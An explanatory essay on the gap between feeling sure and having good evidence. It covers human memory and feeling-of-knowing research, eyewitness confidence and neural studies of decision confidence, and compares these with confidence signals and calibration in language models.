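# Felt confidence and evidential confidence in humans and language models

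## What is the difference between feeling sure and having good evidence?

Felt confidence is a person's sense of being sure. Evidential confidence is the degree of confidence that the available evidence supports, whatever anyone feels or says. The two usually go together, and people call both "confidence" in daily life, but a person can have either without the other. Psychologists have studied this mismatch in people for decades. Since the early 2020s, computer scientists have been asking a related question about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Models readily generate statements such as "I am 95% sure of this answer", but it is unclear what that number measures.

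### Two cases

On the morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, the psychologists Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had first-year students write down how they had heard the news. One student, called RT in *Phantom flashbulbs* (Neisser and Harsch, 1992), wrote that she had been in a religion class when some people walked in talking about an explosion, and that only after class had she gone to her room and watched the coverage. When Neisser and Harsch asked the same students again in the autumn of 1988, RT vividly remembered watching television in her dorm room with her roommate when a news flash came on, then going upstairs to talk to a friend and calling her parents. On a five-point scale, she gave this memory the top rating for how she heard, where she was, what she was doing, who was with her and how she felt.

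RT was sure of a scene that, on the better evidence, never took place. The New Yorker's *You Have No Idea What Happened* overstates this a little when it says that nothing she remembered was accurate, since by her own first account she did watch television in her room. Her case was not unusual. Craik and Jacoby, in *What Are Flashbulb Memories?*, report that judges scored the later accounts for consistency with the first ones, averaging 2.95 out of 7. Eleven of the 40 students scored zero, yet the students remained highly confident. A first report can be wrong too, which is why Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015), in *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*, speak of consistency rather than accuracy.

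In *Confidence, Not Consistency, Characterizes Flashbulb Memories*, Talarico and Rubin (2003) asked 54 students on 12 September 2001 to record a recent everyday event and how they had heard about the previous day's attacks. Over the following months, both memories lost consistency at about the same rate, so the evidence for each weakened about equally, but the students' belief in a memory's accuracy fell only for the everyday event.

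The language model case is clearer because the evidence supports an exact figure. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave short stories to Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba. In one story, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case. It is not in the black one, and the model is asked whether it is in the yellow one. Two cases remain and nothing favours either, so the evidence supports 50%. When the researchers asked for a confidence score from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain), the model gave a 5 in 80% of the 300 stories that left the answer open. Even if the stamp turned out to be in the yellow case, a 5 would be unsupported, because evidential confidence depends only on the information in the story.

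However, it is not quite clear what the 5 measures, because the prompt had the model write its score before any answer. The same model did much better when it only had to complete a sentence about the stamp. It then wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the open stories, and otherwise used words such as "might". Larger models also have trouble matching confidence to evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had six laboratories' flagship models search folders of financial documents for answers, and reports that a model states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong. Felt confidence is at most an analogy for any of these models, since a score of 5 is a piece of output and need not reflect any experience.

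### Belief, action and the sensation of certainty

It is tempting to think that a strong belief just is one that comes with a strong feeling. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, argued against this in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". One trouble is that nobody knows how to put numbers on such feelings. The deeper trouble is that the view gets the facts wrong. The beliefs people hold most firmly often come with hardly any feeling at all, since nobody feels strongly about what he takes for granted. (Few people glow with conviction that the floor will hold.)

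Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly a person believes something by what they are prepared to do because of that belief. The familiar method is betting. Someone who will pay up to 80 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and nothing otherwise, believes that it will rain to a degree of about 0.8. Ramsey also imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The more confident he is, the shorter the distance he will walk to check.

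Feeling sure, being ready to act, and what the evidence supports are therefore three different things. RT would presumably have bet a lot on the television and the roommate. So Ramsey's measure can be used to find how strongly someone believes something, but not whether they should.

In *On Being Certain*, the neurologist Robert Burton (2008) asks the reader to look at a paragraph that seems to be nonsense, in which a seashore is a better place than the street, running is at first better than walking, and a rock will serve as an anchor. When he then supplies the word "kite", every sentence makes sense. Readers don't decide that the paragraph now makes sense, and they can't return to their earlier confusion. In *The Certainty Bias*, an interview with Lehrer, Burton separates a thought from an involuntary assessment of that thought's accuracy. His example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which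 two lines of equal length look unequal. Someone can measure the lines, know that they match, and still feel that this is not right. Burton concludes that feelings of certainty are "involuntary mental sensations, not logical conclusions".

Burton goes further in the preface to his book, claiming that the brain mechanisms behind certainty function independently of reason. *Knowing you are right, even when you are not*, a review on the science blog The Panda's Thumb, quotes the preface at length. His examples support a weaker claim. "Kite" really does explain the paragraph, and the feeling of certainty comes because the sentences fit. A smoke alarm does not reason either, but its warning is usually worth heeding. Burton's better example is the mathematician Ramanujan, who left notebooks of theorems he was certain of. Other mathematicians later proved some of them and found others to be wrong,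 and Burton says Ramanujan himself could not tell which were which. The feeling of certainty is therefore not a proof, but it may well be a clue, and how good a clue depends on what triggers it.

Burton uses "the feeling of knowing" for certainty, conviction and similar states. Psychologists usually reserve the phrase for the sense that one knows something, often before recalling it or without being able to, as with a name on the tip of the tongue.

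### How a language model arrives at an answer

We can describe how a language model works without mentioning feelings. The model breaks its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every list, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens, so the list for the last token of a question comes to depend on the whole question. After the last layer, the model uses this list to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token.

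A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and the only possible next tokens are "Canberra" with a score of 5, "Sydney" with 3 and "Melbourne" with 2. Their probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The program picks either the most likely token or one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

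The layers can do this because of their parameters, billions of adjustable numbers set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an approximation to the distribution of the text it learned from. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question where a base model might continue with more questions. In preference training, they train it to produce outputs that people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare outputs, and developers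 fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

### Four signals

Researchers have four main ways of getting a confidence level out of such a system.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model, which gives its stated confidence. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 30 models give an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. Other studies ask for a percentage or a hedge in words, which *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats as two separate signals. The model generates the "9" in "Confidence: 9" the way it generates any other token, as a likely continuation of the text so far. Nothing in that process forces the 9 to match the probability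 of the answer before it, and the match is often poor.

The confidence a model expresses also depends on how it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five models to score their confidence out of 100. Separately, they offered the models a version of Ramsey's bets, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and nothing for a pass. Under this scoring, a model should answer only if it is more than two-thirds confident. Yet the models passed 27% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

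Token-probability confidence is the probability that the model's output distribution assigns to the answer it gave. For multiple-choice questions, Zhang and colleagues applied softmax to the scores for the option letters alone and took the probability of the chosen letter. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is the only signal that exists by construction, since a model must compute it to write anything. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, notes that even closed commercial models often return token probabilities, but many deployed systems do not expose them.

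Because it is internal and numerical, token probability can look like the model's evidence. It is only a proxy for evidential confidence, and Zhang and colleagues warn against treating it as more. It measures how likely certain words are as a continuation, given everything training has put into the parameters. If people often repeat a mistake in writing, the mistaken answer can be a very likely continuation. In free text the probability also splits between wordings, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" each get a share of what is really one answer. And the stamp stories show how far probabilities can drift from the evidence in plain view. Where Qwen3-4B wrongly gave a 5, the probability of the token "5" averaged 0.95. (That is the probability of the score and not of an answer about the stamp, but it was no accident of sampling.)

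Researchers measure a model's consistency by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, but even someone who didn't know that could tell that at least two of the answers were wrong, because all three differ. When answers are longer, researchers first group those that mean the same thing. They often measure the spread as semantic entropy, which is zero when all the answers share one meaning and rises as their meanings vary more.

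Variation in a model's answers to the same question is a good warning of error, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, 28% of the distinct cases were confidently wrong for every person who ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. A minority of GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key.

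The last signal requires access to the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce. A researcher records them for many questions, notes which questions the model answered correctly, and fits a simple classifier, called a probe, that weighs these numbers to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Ghosh and colleagues instead trained a probe to predict, before the model had written anything, whether ten sampled answers would disagree. However, a probe can predict well without detecting any self-assessment in the model. In 9 of 11 comparisons on factual questions, their probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question.

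### Calibration and discrimination

We can work out evidential confidence exactly for the stamp, but rarely in other cases. Researchers therefore mostly check a signal against outcomes, and they can check two different things.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence should be right. It is usually measured by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1.0 is perfect. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication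 in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) apply both ideas to people, as two sides of metacognition, the monitoring and judging of one's own thinking.

Take ten answers of which six are right, and suppose that every one of them gets 95%. There is a single group, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.60, so ECE is 0.35. All pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose that the right answers get 99% and the wrong ones 90%. Every right answer outranks every wrong one and AUROC is 1.0. Yet with each value as its own group,

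ECE = 0.6 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0 − 0.90| = 0.366,

or about 0.37, which is slightly worse than before. Anyone who knew to distrust everything below 95% would catch all four mistakes, while someone who took "90%" at face value would accept answers that are always wrong.

Confidence can also be well calibrated but useless for sorting right answers from wrong ones. If all ten answers are given 60%, ECE falls to zero, but the confidence level no longer indicates which answers to believe. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but has this flaw. Calibration therefore falls short of evidential confidence, because the evidence differs from question to question and a constant confidence level cannot reflect those differences.

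Ghosh and colleagues compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After the researchers converted stated confidence into probabilities, it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers (lower is better). Stated confidence scored well because it stayed close to the 28% average. Agreement did twice as well on a measure of how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone with time to double-check only some of the answers would therefore have done better using agreement, despite its worse ECE.

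## What produces the human feeling of knowing, and how often is it right?

People often feel that they know a name they cannot recall. This makes the feeling of knowing convenient to study, because an experimenter can record its strength before anyone finds out whether the person was right. Psychologists were measuring its discrimination and calibration long before anyone did so for language models.

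### Hart's experiment

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, introduced the method that most later studies use. A person tries to recall the answer to a general-knowledge question, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. If they fail, they predict whether they would recognise the answer. Then they take a multiple-choice test, in this case with the options Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. The experimenter repeats this with many questions and checks whether people do better on the ones they felt they knew. The method works because recognition is usually easier than recall, so the test reveals knowledge that the first attempt missed.

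Hart tried this on groups of 22 and 16 people and concluded that the feeling of knowing was a relatively accurate indicator of what they had in memory. Dozens of experiments followed. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) gives the standard finding that the feeling predicts recognition reliably better than chance but far from perfectly.

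In their own test of 32 students, they measured the relationship with a statistic called gamma. Like AUROC, gamma compares right answers with wrong ones in pairs, but it leaves out ties. It is the share of pairs in which the right answer came with the stronger feeling of knowing, minus the share in which the wrong one did. The students averaged 0.29, which means the right answer came with the stronger feeling in about 65 pairs out of 100. Lucky guesses explain some of the shortfall, since a student who knows nothing will still pick the right one of four options a quarter of the time.

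Hart thought that the mind has a monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when the person cannot retrieve it. *How Do We Know That We Know* (Koriat, 1993) compares this to a computer finding a file's name in a directory without opening the file. If Hart was right, the feeling of knowing is accurate because it comes from detecting the memory directly, and only its mistakes need explaining. *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024) reports that psychologists largely abandoned such models in the 1990s. In both of the accounts that replaced them, people infer what they know from clues.

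### Familiarity with the question

The first account is that a question feels answerable when the question itself is familiar. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing*, Reder and Ritter (1992) repeatedly gave people arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) describes the procedure in detail. Each time a problem appeared, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. This deadline was meant to make them choose before they could retrieve anything. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they had chosen retrieval, or 20 seconds if they had chosen calculation, and correct retrievals paid much better.

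People usually chose well. But Reder and Ritter also included old problems with the sign changed, so someone who had practised 25 + 39 might see 25 × 39. People had never solved these altered problems, yet they were just as likely to think they knew the answers to them as to the originals. The number of times they had seen a problem's parts predicted their feeling of knowing better than whether they knew the answer did.

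This result could also have arisen if people mistook 25 × 39 for the old problem and were already starting to recall the old answer. Schunn and colleagues therefore made some problems familiar while giving people little chance to learn the answers. They used multiplication and an invented operation called "sharp". For example, 52 # 34 is the last two digits of (5 + 3) × (2 + 4) × 3, which are 44. A quarter of the trials used special problems that people got to answer only two times out of seven. The other five times, the screen went blank as soon as people chose whether to retrieve the answer or calculate it. Their choices still followed their familiarity with the problem, and in a second experiment this held even when they had practised the problems a day earlier.

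The same thing happens with words. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn pairs of words and later recall the second word from the first. People who had already seen the first word in an unrelated task felt more able to recognise its partner but recalled it no more often. Producing the second word themselves, instead of reading it, improved their recall without making them feel surer. In a later experiment with general-knowledge questions, however, showing people the answers beforehand did raise the feeling. Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues (2016), in *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, found stronger feelings of knowing when they showed the question in a familiar setting.

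Anything that makes a question familiar without teaching the answer will make people wrongly confident that they know it. Someone who reads about French politics every week may feel sure they know the finance minister's name, even though they have only ever skimmed past it.

### What comes to mind

Koriat places the source of the feeling a step later, in the search for the answer. When someone tries to remember a name, fragments come to mind, such as a first letter, similar names, or the occasion when they met the person. In his accessibility model, the feeling depends on how much comes to mind and how easily. People can't directly check whether the fragments are correct, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

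To test this, Koriat used material that people could not have known beforehand. Thirty students saw a string of four consonants, such as TLBN, for one second, and then named the colours of words for 18 seconds. They reported as many letters as they could and rated, from 0 to 100, their chances of picking out the string from eight options. The average rating rose from 18 when they reported no letters to 88 when they reported four. Among trials with the same number of correct letters, ratings generally rose with each additional wrong letter, while recognition fell. Twice, a student reported four letters that were all wrong. Both times, the letters were the string from the previous trial, and the two ratings averaged 90.

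Even if wrong letters add to the feeling of knowing, the feeling still predicts recognition because 89% of the letters students reported were correct. A student who came up with more letters therefore generally had more correct ones. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports that simply counting the letters predicted recognition about as well as the students' own ratings did (gammas of 0.58 and 0.55). The scoring probably helped keep wrong letters rare. Students lost all the points for a trial if they reported a single wrong letter, so they had good reason to leave out letters they doubted.

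General-knowledge questions give people more opportunities to go wrong. In *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, Koriat (1995) asked 36 students 95 such questions. After each question, whether or not they had given an answer, the students rated their chances of picking the right one from four options. Ratings averaged 95% after a right answer, 84% after a wrong answer and 59% after no answer, so they depended more on whether students had produced an answer than on whether it was right.

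Koriat had deliberately included many questions that bring wrong answers to mind, such as which US state Yale University is in. None of the Israeli students knew that it is Connecticut, but 42% gave an answer, naming nine other states in total. On the 37 questions to which most answers were wrong, students with the stronger feelings of knowing rated their chances of choosing correctly at 94% on average, but did so only 30.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. A student who has just written down a wrong answer is likely to pick it again, but the result was much the same for questions that the student had left blank, with an average rating of 92% and 36% correct. On the 52 questions to which most answers were right, the same students were only slightly overconfident.

 

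Norman, Blakstad and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*, tested 26 people and found that the feeling of knowing grew with the amount of correct partial knowledge, but not in the same way with incorrect knowledge. Koriat's students, too, rated their right answers somewhat higher than their wrong ones. He proposes that correct information tends to come to mind faster, so people can partly judge its accuracy by its speed.

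The two accounts are compatible. Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that familiarity first determines whether a person searches memory, and that what the search brings to mind then shapes the feeling of knowing. They varied both familiarity and the amount that came to mind in one set of questions, and found that the amount mattered mostly when the question was familiar. This pattern held for delayed judgments but not for immediate ones, as expected if the search takes time.

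### Feelings and judgments

On *University Challenge*, a British television quiz, contestants often press the buzzer before the question is finished and before they have an answer. Fernández Velasco and Loev use this as an example of a metacognitive feeling, an experience that arises automatically from how a person's thinking is going. A metacognitive judgment instead comes from deliberate inference. A contestant who reasons that the question is about South Africa, and that they know very little about the country, has made such a judgment, perhaps without feeling anything.

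On both of the accounts above, the automatic feeling is also an inference from clues rather than a direct reading of memory, but the person does not notice making it. This makes its mistakes harder to correct, because people can only discount an influence they know about. In one experiment that Fernández Velasco and Loev describe, researchers made people's seats vibrate, too faintly for them to notice, just as some of the items in a memory test appeared. People became more likely to say that they had seen those items before, whether or not they had.

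Hart's method does not separate feelings from judgments very well. A rating of 80 could come from a strong feeling, a calculation of how much one usually knows about planets, or both.

### Fluency and repeated statements

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the ease with which people take in or recall something. It affects the feeling of knowing, and Bernstein (2005) lists other effects on how long people think they saw something, how clear it looked, how much they like it and whether they believe it.

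People are more inclined to believe a statement they have met before. This is called the illusory truth effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino demonstrated it in 1977. In three sessions, two weeks apart, they had students rate 60 plausible statements from 1 to 7 for how likely each was to be true. Some were true and some false, and all were on matters the students were unlikely to know about. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and the other 40 were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of the new ones stayed about the same.

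The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take the ease as a sign of truth. A rise of half a point leaves the average not far above the middle of the scale, so three exposures did not make anyone certain on their own. Nor is it always foolish to trust repetition. If several people have checked a fact independently, hearing it from all of them is good evidence. Hearing one unchecked claim several times is not, but it may feel much the same. (Ease of reading could likewise mislead people who check a language model's fluent text.)

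### How often the feeling is right

Across all 95 of Koriat's questions, including the deceptive ones, students recognised 68% of the answers they felt surer about and 43% of the others. All 36 students did better on the questions where their feeling of knowing was stronger. The feeling therefore distinguished answers they were more likely to recognise from those they were less likely to recognise, but it was poorly calibrated, since their average ratings for the two sets of questions were 96% and 54%. These figures depend heavily on Koriat's choice of questions. The feeling would have been right more often with fewer deceptive questions, so there is no single answer to how often it is right.

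The feeling of knowing can be useful even when it is only moderately accurate. Nelson and colleagues found that when people had no guess to offer, those with a stronger feeling of knowing about a question searched longer before giving up. This is a sensible use of effort if the feeling is right more often than not.

People's confidence in an answer they have already given may be a better guide than a feeling of knowing. Irak, Soylu and Yavuz (2023), in *Comparing event-related potentials of retrospective and prospective metacognitive judgments*, tested 82 people on general knowledge and on word pairs they had just learned. They calculated metacognitive efficiency, which is how well people's ratings separate their right answers from their wrong ones, relative to how well they do on the task. On general knowledge, it was 25% for feelings of knowing and 56% for confidence after answering. On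 word pairs, it was 49% and 73%. The differences were not statistically significant, so this is only weak support.

### Eyewitnesses

The most consequential evidence about confidence after answering comes from eyewitnesses. In a police line-up, a witness sees a suspect among "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent, and says whether any of them is the culprit. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017), John Wixted and Gary Wells argued that a witness's confidence is a good indicator of accuracy for a first identification under good conditions, contrary to what many psychologists had long told courts. The line-up should contain only one suspect, who should not stand out. The police should warn the witness that the culprit may not be there. The officer in charge should not know which person is the suspect, and should record the witness's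 confidence straight away. In experiments that met these conditions, witnesses who identified the suspect with high confidence were usually right well over 90% of the time, and those with low confidence were wrong much more often.

Many witnesses who helped to convict innocent people were confident at the trial but had been less certain at first. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined the trial records of 161 people whom witnesses had misidentified and DNA evidence later cleared. In 57% of the cases, the witness said at the trial that they had not been certain at first. Jennifer Thompson looked at photographs for several minutes before saying that she thought Ronald Cotton was the man who had raped her. After encouragement from the police and a second line-up, she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before a DNA test cleared him.

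Critics replied that these findings are easy to misuse. James Sauer, Matthew Palmer and Neil Brewer argued in 2019 that an average over many witnesses is an unreliable basis for judging one of them. Shari Berkowitz and colleagues, including Garrett and the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus, warned that real line-ups often don't meet the conditions these findings depend on, and that witnesses can be highly confident and wrong even at the first test.

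The accuracy of a confident identification also depends on how often line-ups contain the culprit, as Wixted and Wells discuss. Suppose that confident identifications of the suspect are right 95% of the time, or 19 times for every one wrong, when half of all line-ups contain the culprit. If the police are less careful about whom they suspect, and only a quarter of their line-ups contain the culprit, the odds that the suspect is guilty, before any witness identifies them, fall from 1:1 to 1:3. Equally good witnesses would then be right 19 times for every 3 times they were wrong, or about 86% of the time. A witness's confidence would still be strong evidence, but a court that assumed 95% accuracy would convict many more innocent people than it expected.

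Most of Wixted and Wells's conditions rule out reasons a face might seem right other than memory of the crime. A suspect who stands out draws attention, an officer's reaction can reassure a hesitant witness, and a face from an earlier line-up is familiar whether or not the person was at the crime. Clues of this kind raised the feeling of knowing for 25 × 39.

Good procedure cannot remove every misleading clue, because some are in memory from the start. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, had people study lists of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", all related to a word that was not on the list, in this case "sleep". In a test straight afterwards, people recalled the missing word 40% of the time, and they later recognised it with high confidence. Confidence is a good guide when what comes to mind about a question is mostly true, and when it comes to mind easily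 because the person has learned the answer. People can sometimes check the second condition by asking themselves where they learned the answer. The first is harder for them to check, because the question presumably felt like any other they could answer to the students who placed Yale in the wrong state.

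## How does the brain compute confidence, and can certainty arise without evidence?

The evidence Koriat's students had for placing Yale in the wrong state is hard to measure because it came from years of half-remembered reading and conversation. Neuroscientists avoid this problem by studying much simpler decisions, such as whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. They can then control the strength of the evidence, record brain activity as the evidence arrives, and sometimes alter that activity to see whether confidence changes when the evidence does not. Much of this work uses monkeys and rats, which cannot rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They show it as Ramsey's traveller does, by what they are prepared to do.

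### Monkeys that can decline a gamble

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) showed two monkeys moving dots for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. After a delay, the monkeys looked at one of two targets to indicate which way the dots had moved, a choice that was harder when fewer dots moved together. A right answer earned a drink, and a wrong one led to a short time-out. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay. Looking at it earned a drink about 80% as large, whichever way the dots had moved.

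This is one of Ramsey's bets, adapted for monkeys. Computer scientists have since given language models a similar option to decline to answer. Ignoring the time-out, a monkey that wants to drink as much as possible should take the sure reward whenever its chance of being right is below 80%.

The monkeys did take the sure reward more often when few dots moved together or the display was brief. This alone would not show that they had any sense of how well they had seen the dots on a given trial, because they could simply have learned that weak motion tends to bring fewer rewards. But Kiani and Shadlen also found that, at almost every level of difficulty, the monkeys were more accurate when they had turned down the sure reward than when it was not offered. So even among equally hard trials, they must have been opting out of those on which they would have done badly. The same thing happened when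 the researchers replayed identical patterns of dots. The monkeys' confidence therefore depended on how their brains registered the evidence, which varies between viewings of the same display.

Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the brain active in planning eye movements. As evidence builds up for one of the targets, neurons that respond to that target's position fire faster, and those that respond to the opposite position fire more slowly. On trials where the monkey later took the sure reward, the firing had tended to settle in between, even before the sure target appeared. Firing also varied less between those trials than it would have if the intermediate average came from mixing trials with high firing and trials with low firing.

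They propose that the brain keeps something like a running total of the evidence, which rises with each sign of rightward motion and falls with each sign of leftward motion. Whether the total is positive or negative determines the choice. Its size and the time it took to build up determine how likely the choice is to be right. Time matters because a clear display usually leads to a quick decision. On this view, the same signal can provide both a choice and a level of confidence. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2025) reports that neurons in the same area carry information about whether a choice is correct shortly before the monkey makes it.

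### Rats that wait for water

In an opt-out experiment, a monkey that takes the sure reward never indicates a direction, so each trial reveals either a choice or a doubt about it, but not both. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) recorded both on the same trial in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*. Ten rats sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to a port on the left or the right, depending on which odour was stronger. After a correct choice, water arrived at an unpredictable time between 0.5 and 8 seconds later. After an incorrect choice, nothing happened, so the rat had to decide when to give up and start again. The researchers also withheld the water after 10–15% of correct choices to measure how long the rats would wait.

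Lak and colleagues worked out how long a rat should wait. Each moment without water makes it more likely that the choice was wrong, so the chance of getting water in the next moment keeps falling. The rat should leave when it could expect to earn water faster by starting a new trial. If C is the probability that its choice was right, k is the rate at which it could earn rewards elsewhere, and τ describes how spread out the delays are (1.5 seconds here), then

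best waiting time = τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − kτ)/(kτ) ].

Suppose a rat can earn a drop of water every 7.5 seconds by moving on, which makes kτ equal to 0.2. It should then wait 5.4 seconds if it is 90% confident, 2.7 seconds if it is 60% confident, and 2.1 seconds if it is only guessing.

The real rats behaved much as the formula predicts, and the choices they waited longest on were more often right. The easier the mixture had been, the longer they waited after a right choice and the sooner they gave up after a wrong one. There is a simpler explanation for this than that the rats realised they had got an easy one wrong.

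Some of the same researchers had earlier found neurons in the rats' orbitofrontal cortex whose firing tracked confidence. This region at the front of the brain helps to evaluate expected outcomes. Masset, Ott and colleagues report in *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex* that single neurons there track confidence whichever sense supplied the evidence. When Lak and colleagues inactivated the region, the rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting no longer properly reflected their confidence. The rats therefore needed this region to act on their confidence but not to choose. It is less clear that they needed it to compute confidence, because waiting also depends on patience and how much they value the water.

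### Noticing a mistake

People sometimes know they have pressed the wrong button almost as soon as they press it. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) ask what kind of computation would make this possible.

In what they call a first-order model, a single internal signal determines both the choice and the confidence. Call the signal X. It averages +1 when the dots move right and −1 when they move left, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A person who says "right" whenever X is above zero will be correct about 84% of the time. If the two directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

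P(dots moved right | X) = 1/(1 + e^(−2X)).

If X is 0.5, the person says "right" and should be 73% confident. If X is only 0.05, they should be about 52% confident. But their confidence in their answer can never fall below 50%, because as soon as X drops below zero they say "left" instead. Someone who worked like this could be very unsure, but could never think they had probably just made a mistake.

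Even this model reproduces what the rats did. When the evidence is strong, noise rarely pushes X to the wrong side of zero, and when it does, X usually ends up only just across, so confidence after a mistake on an easy trial is low. When the evidence is weak, noise can more easily push X far in the wrong direction, so mistakes on hard trials come with more confidence. The rats may have given up early after mistakes on easy trials because the evidence they registered was weak, without thinking that they were probably wrong.

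One explanation for error detection is that evidence keeps arriving after the choice. Suppose that X is 0.3, so the person says "right" with 65% confidence. The brain then finishes processing what the eyes saw, which adds a second sample of the same kind of evidence, −0.8. The total is now −0.5, and the probability that the dots moved right is only 27%, so the person notices the mistake. However, Fleming and Daw point out that people detect some errors very quickly, perhaps too quickly for this explanation.

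They therefore propose a second-order model, in which confidence comes from a separate computation that evaluates the choice. This computation uses its own sample of the evidence, which only partly overlaps with the one that drove the choice. They compare the way the brain judges its own choice to the way one person judges another's answer. Suppose that Anna and Ben watch the dots together and Ben says "left". Anna doesn't know exactly what Ben saw, but she has her own impression and a rough idea of how reliable he is. If she clearly saw the dots go right, she will conclude that he is probably wrong. If she couldn't tell, she should still think that he is probably right, with a confidence of about 70% in one of their simulations.

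Both continued evidence and a second-order computation can therefore explain why people notice their mistakes, while the simplest first-order model cannot. The second-order model differs in treating a person's own answer as evidence, so people should judge their chances of being right better after answering than before, just as Anna learned something from hearing what Ben said. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, in which confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better when people rated it after deciding rather than before. The model also predicted lower overall confidence when people decided first. The ratings were lower, but not by a statistically significant amount. People who rate their confidence later have also had longer to think, so continued evidence might explain the better separation too.

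Either way, confidence is an inference, and it can be wrong even when the evidence is sound. Fleming and Daw kept the evidence in their simulations the same and changed only the model's assumptions about how noisy its signals were. This produced overconfidence in some cases and underconfidence in others. Similarly, a person who overestimates how well they can see will be too confident in what they think they saw, even if their reasoning is otherwise correct.

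### What brain scans add

Brain imaging lets researchers look for signs of confidence across the whole human brain, though far less precisely than recording from single neurons does. In *Thinking about thinking*, Vaccaro and Fleming (2018) combined 47 imaging studies in which a total of 2,215 participants judged their own decisions or memories. The studies reported 739 places where brain activity was related to these judgments. Vaccaro and Fleming tested whether those places were closer together than if they were scattered at random.

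They found eight clusters. Four were in the prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring medial frontal cortex, and two were in and around the left and right insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain. The other two were in the precuneus, towards the back of the brain, and the ventral striatum, a deeper region involved in reward. Some regions were more specific to one kind of judgment. For example, judgments about memory were more likely to involve the area around the hippocampus.

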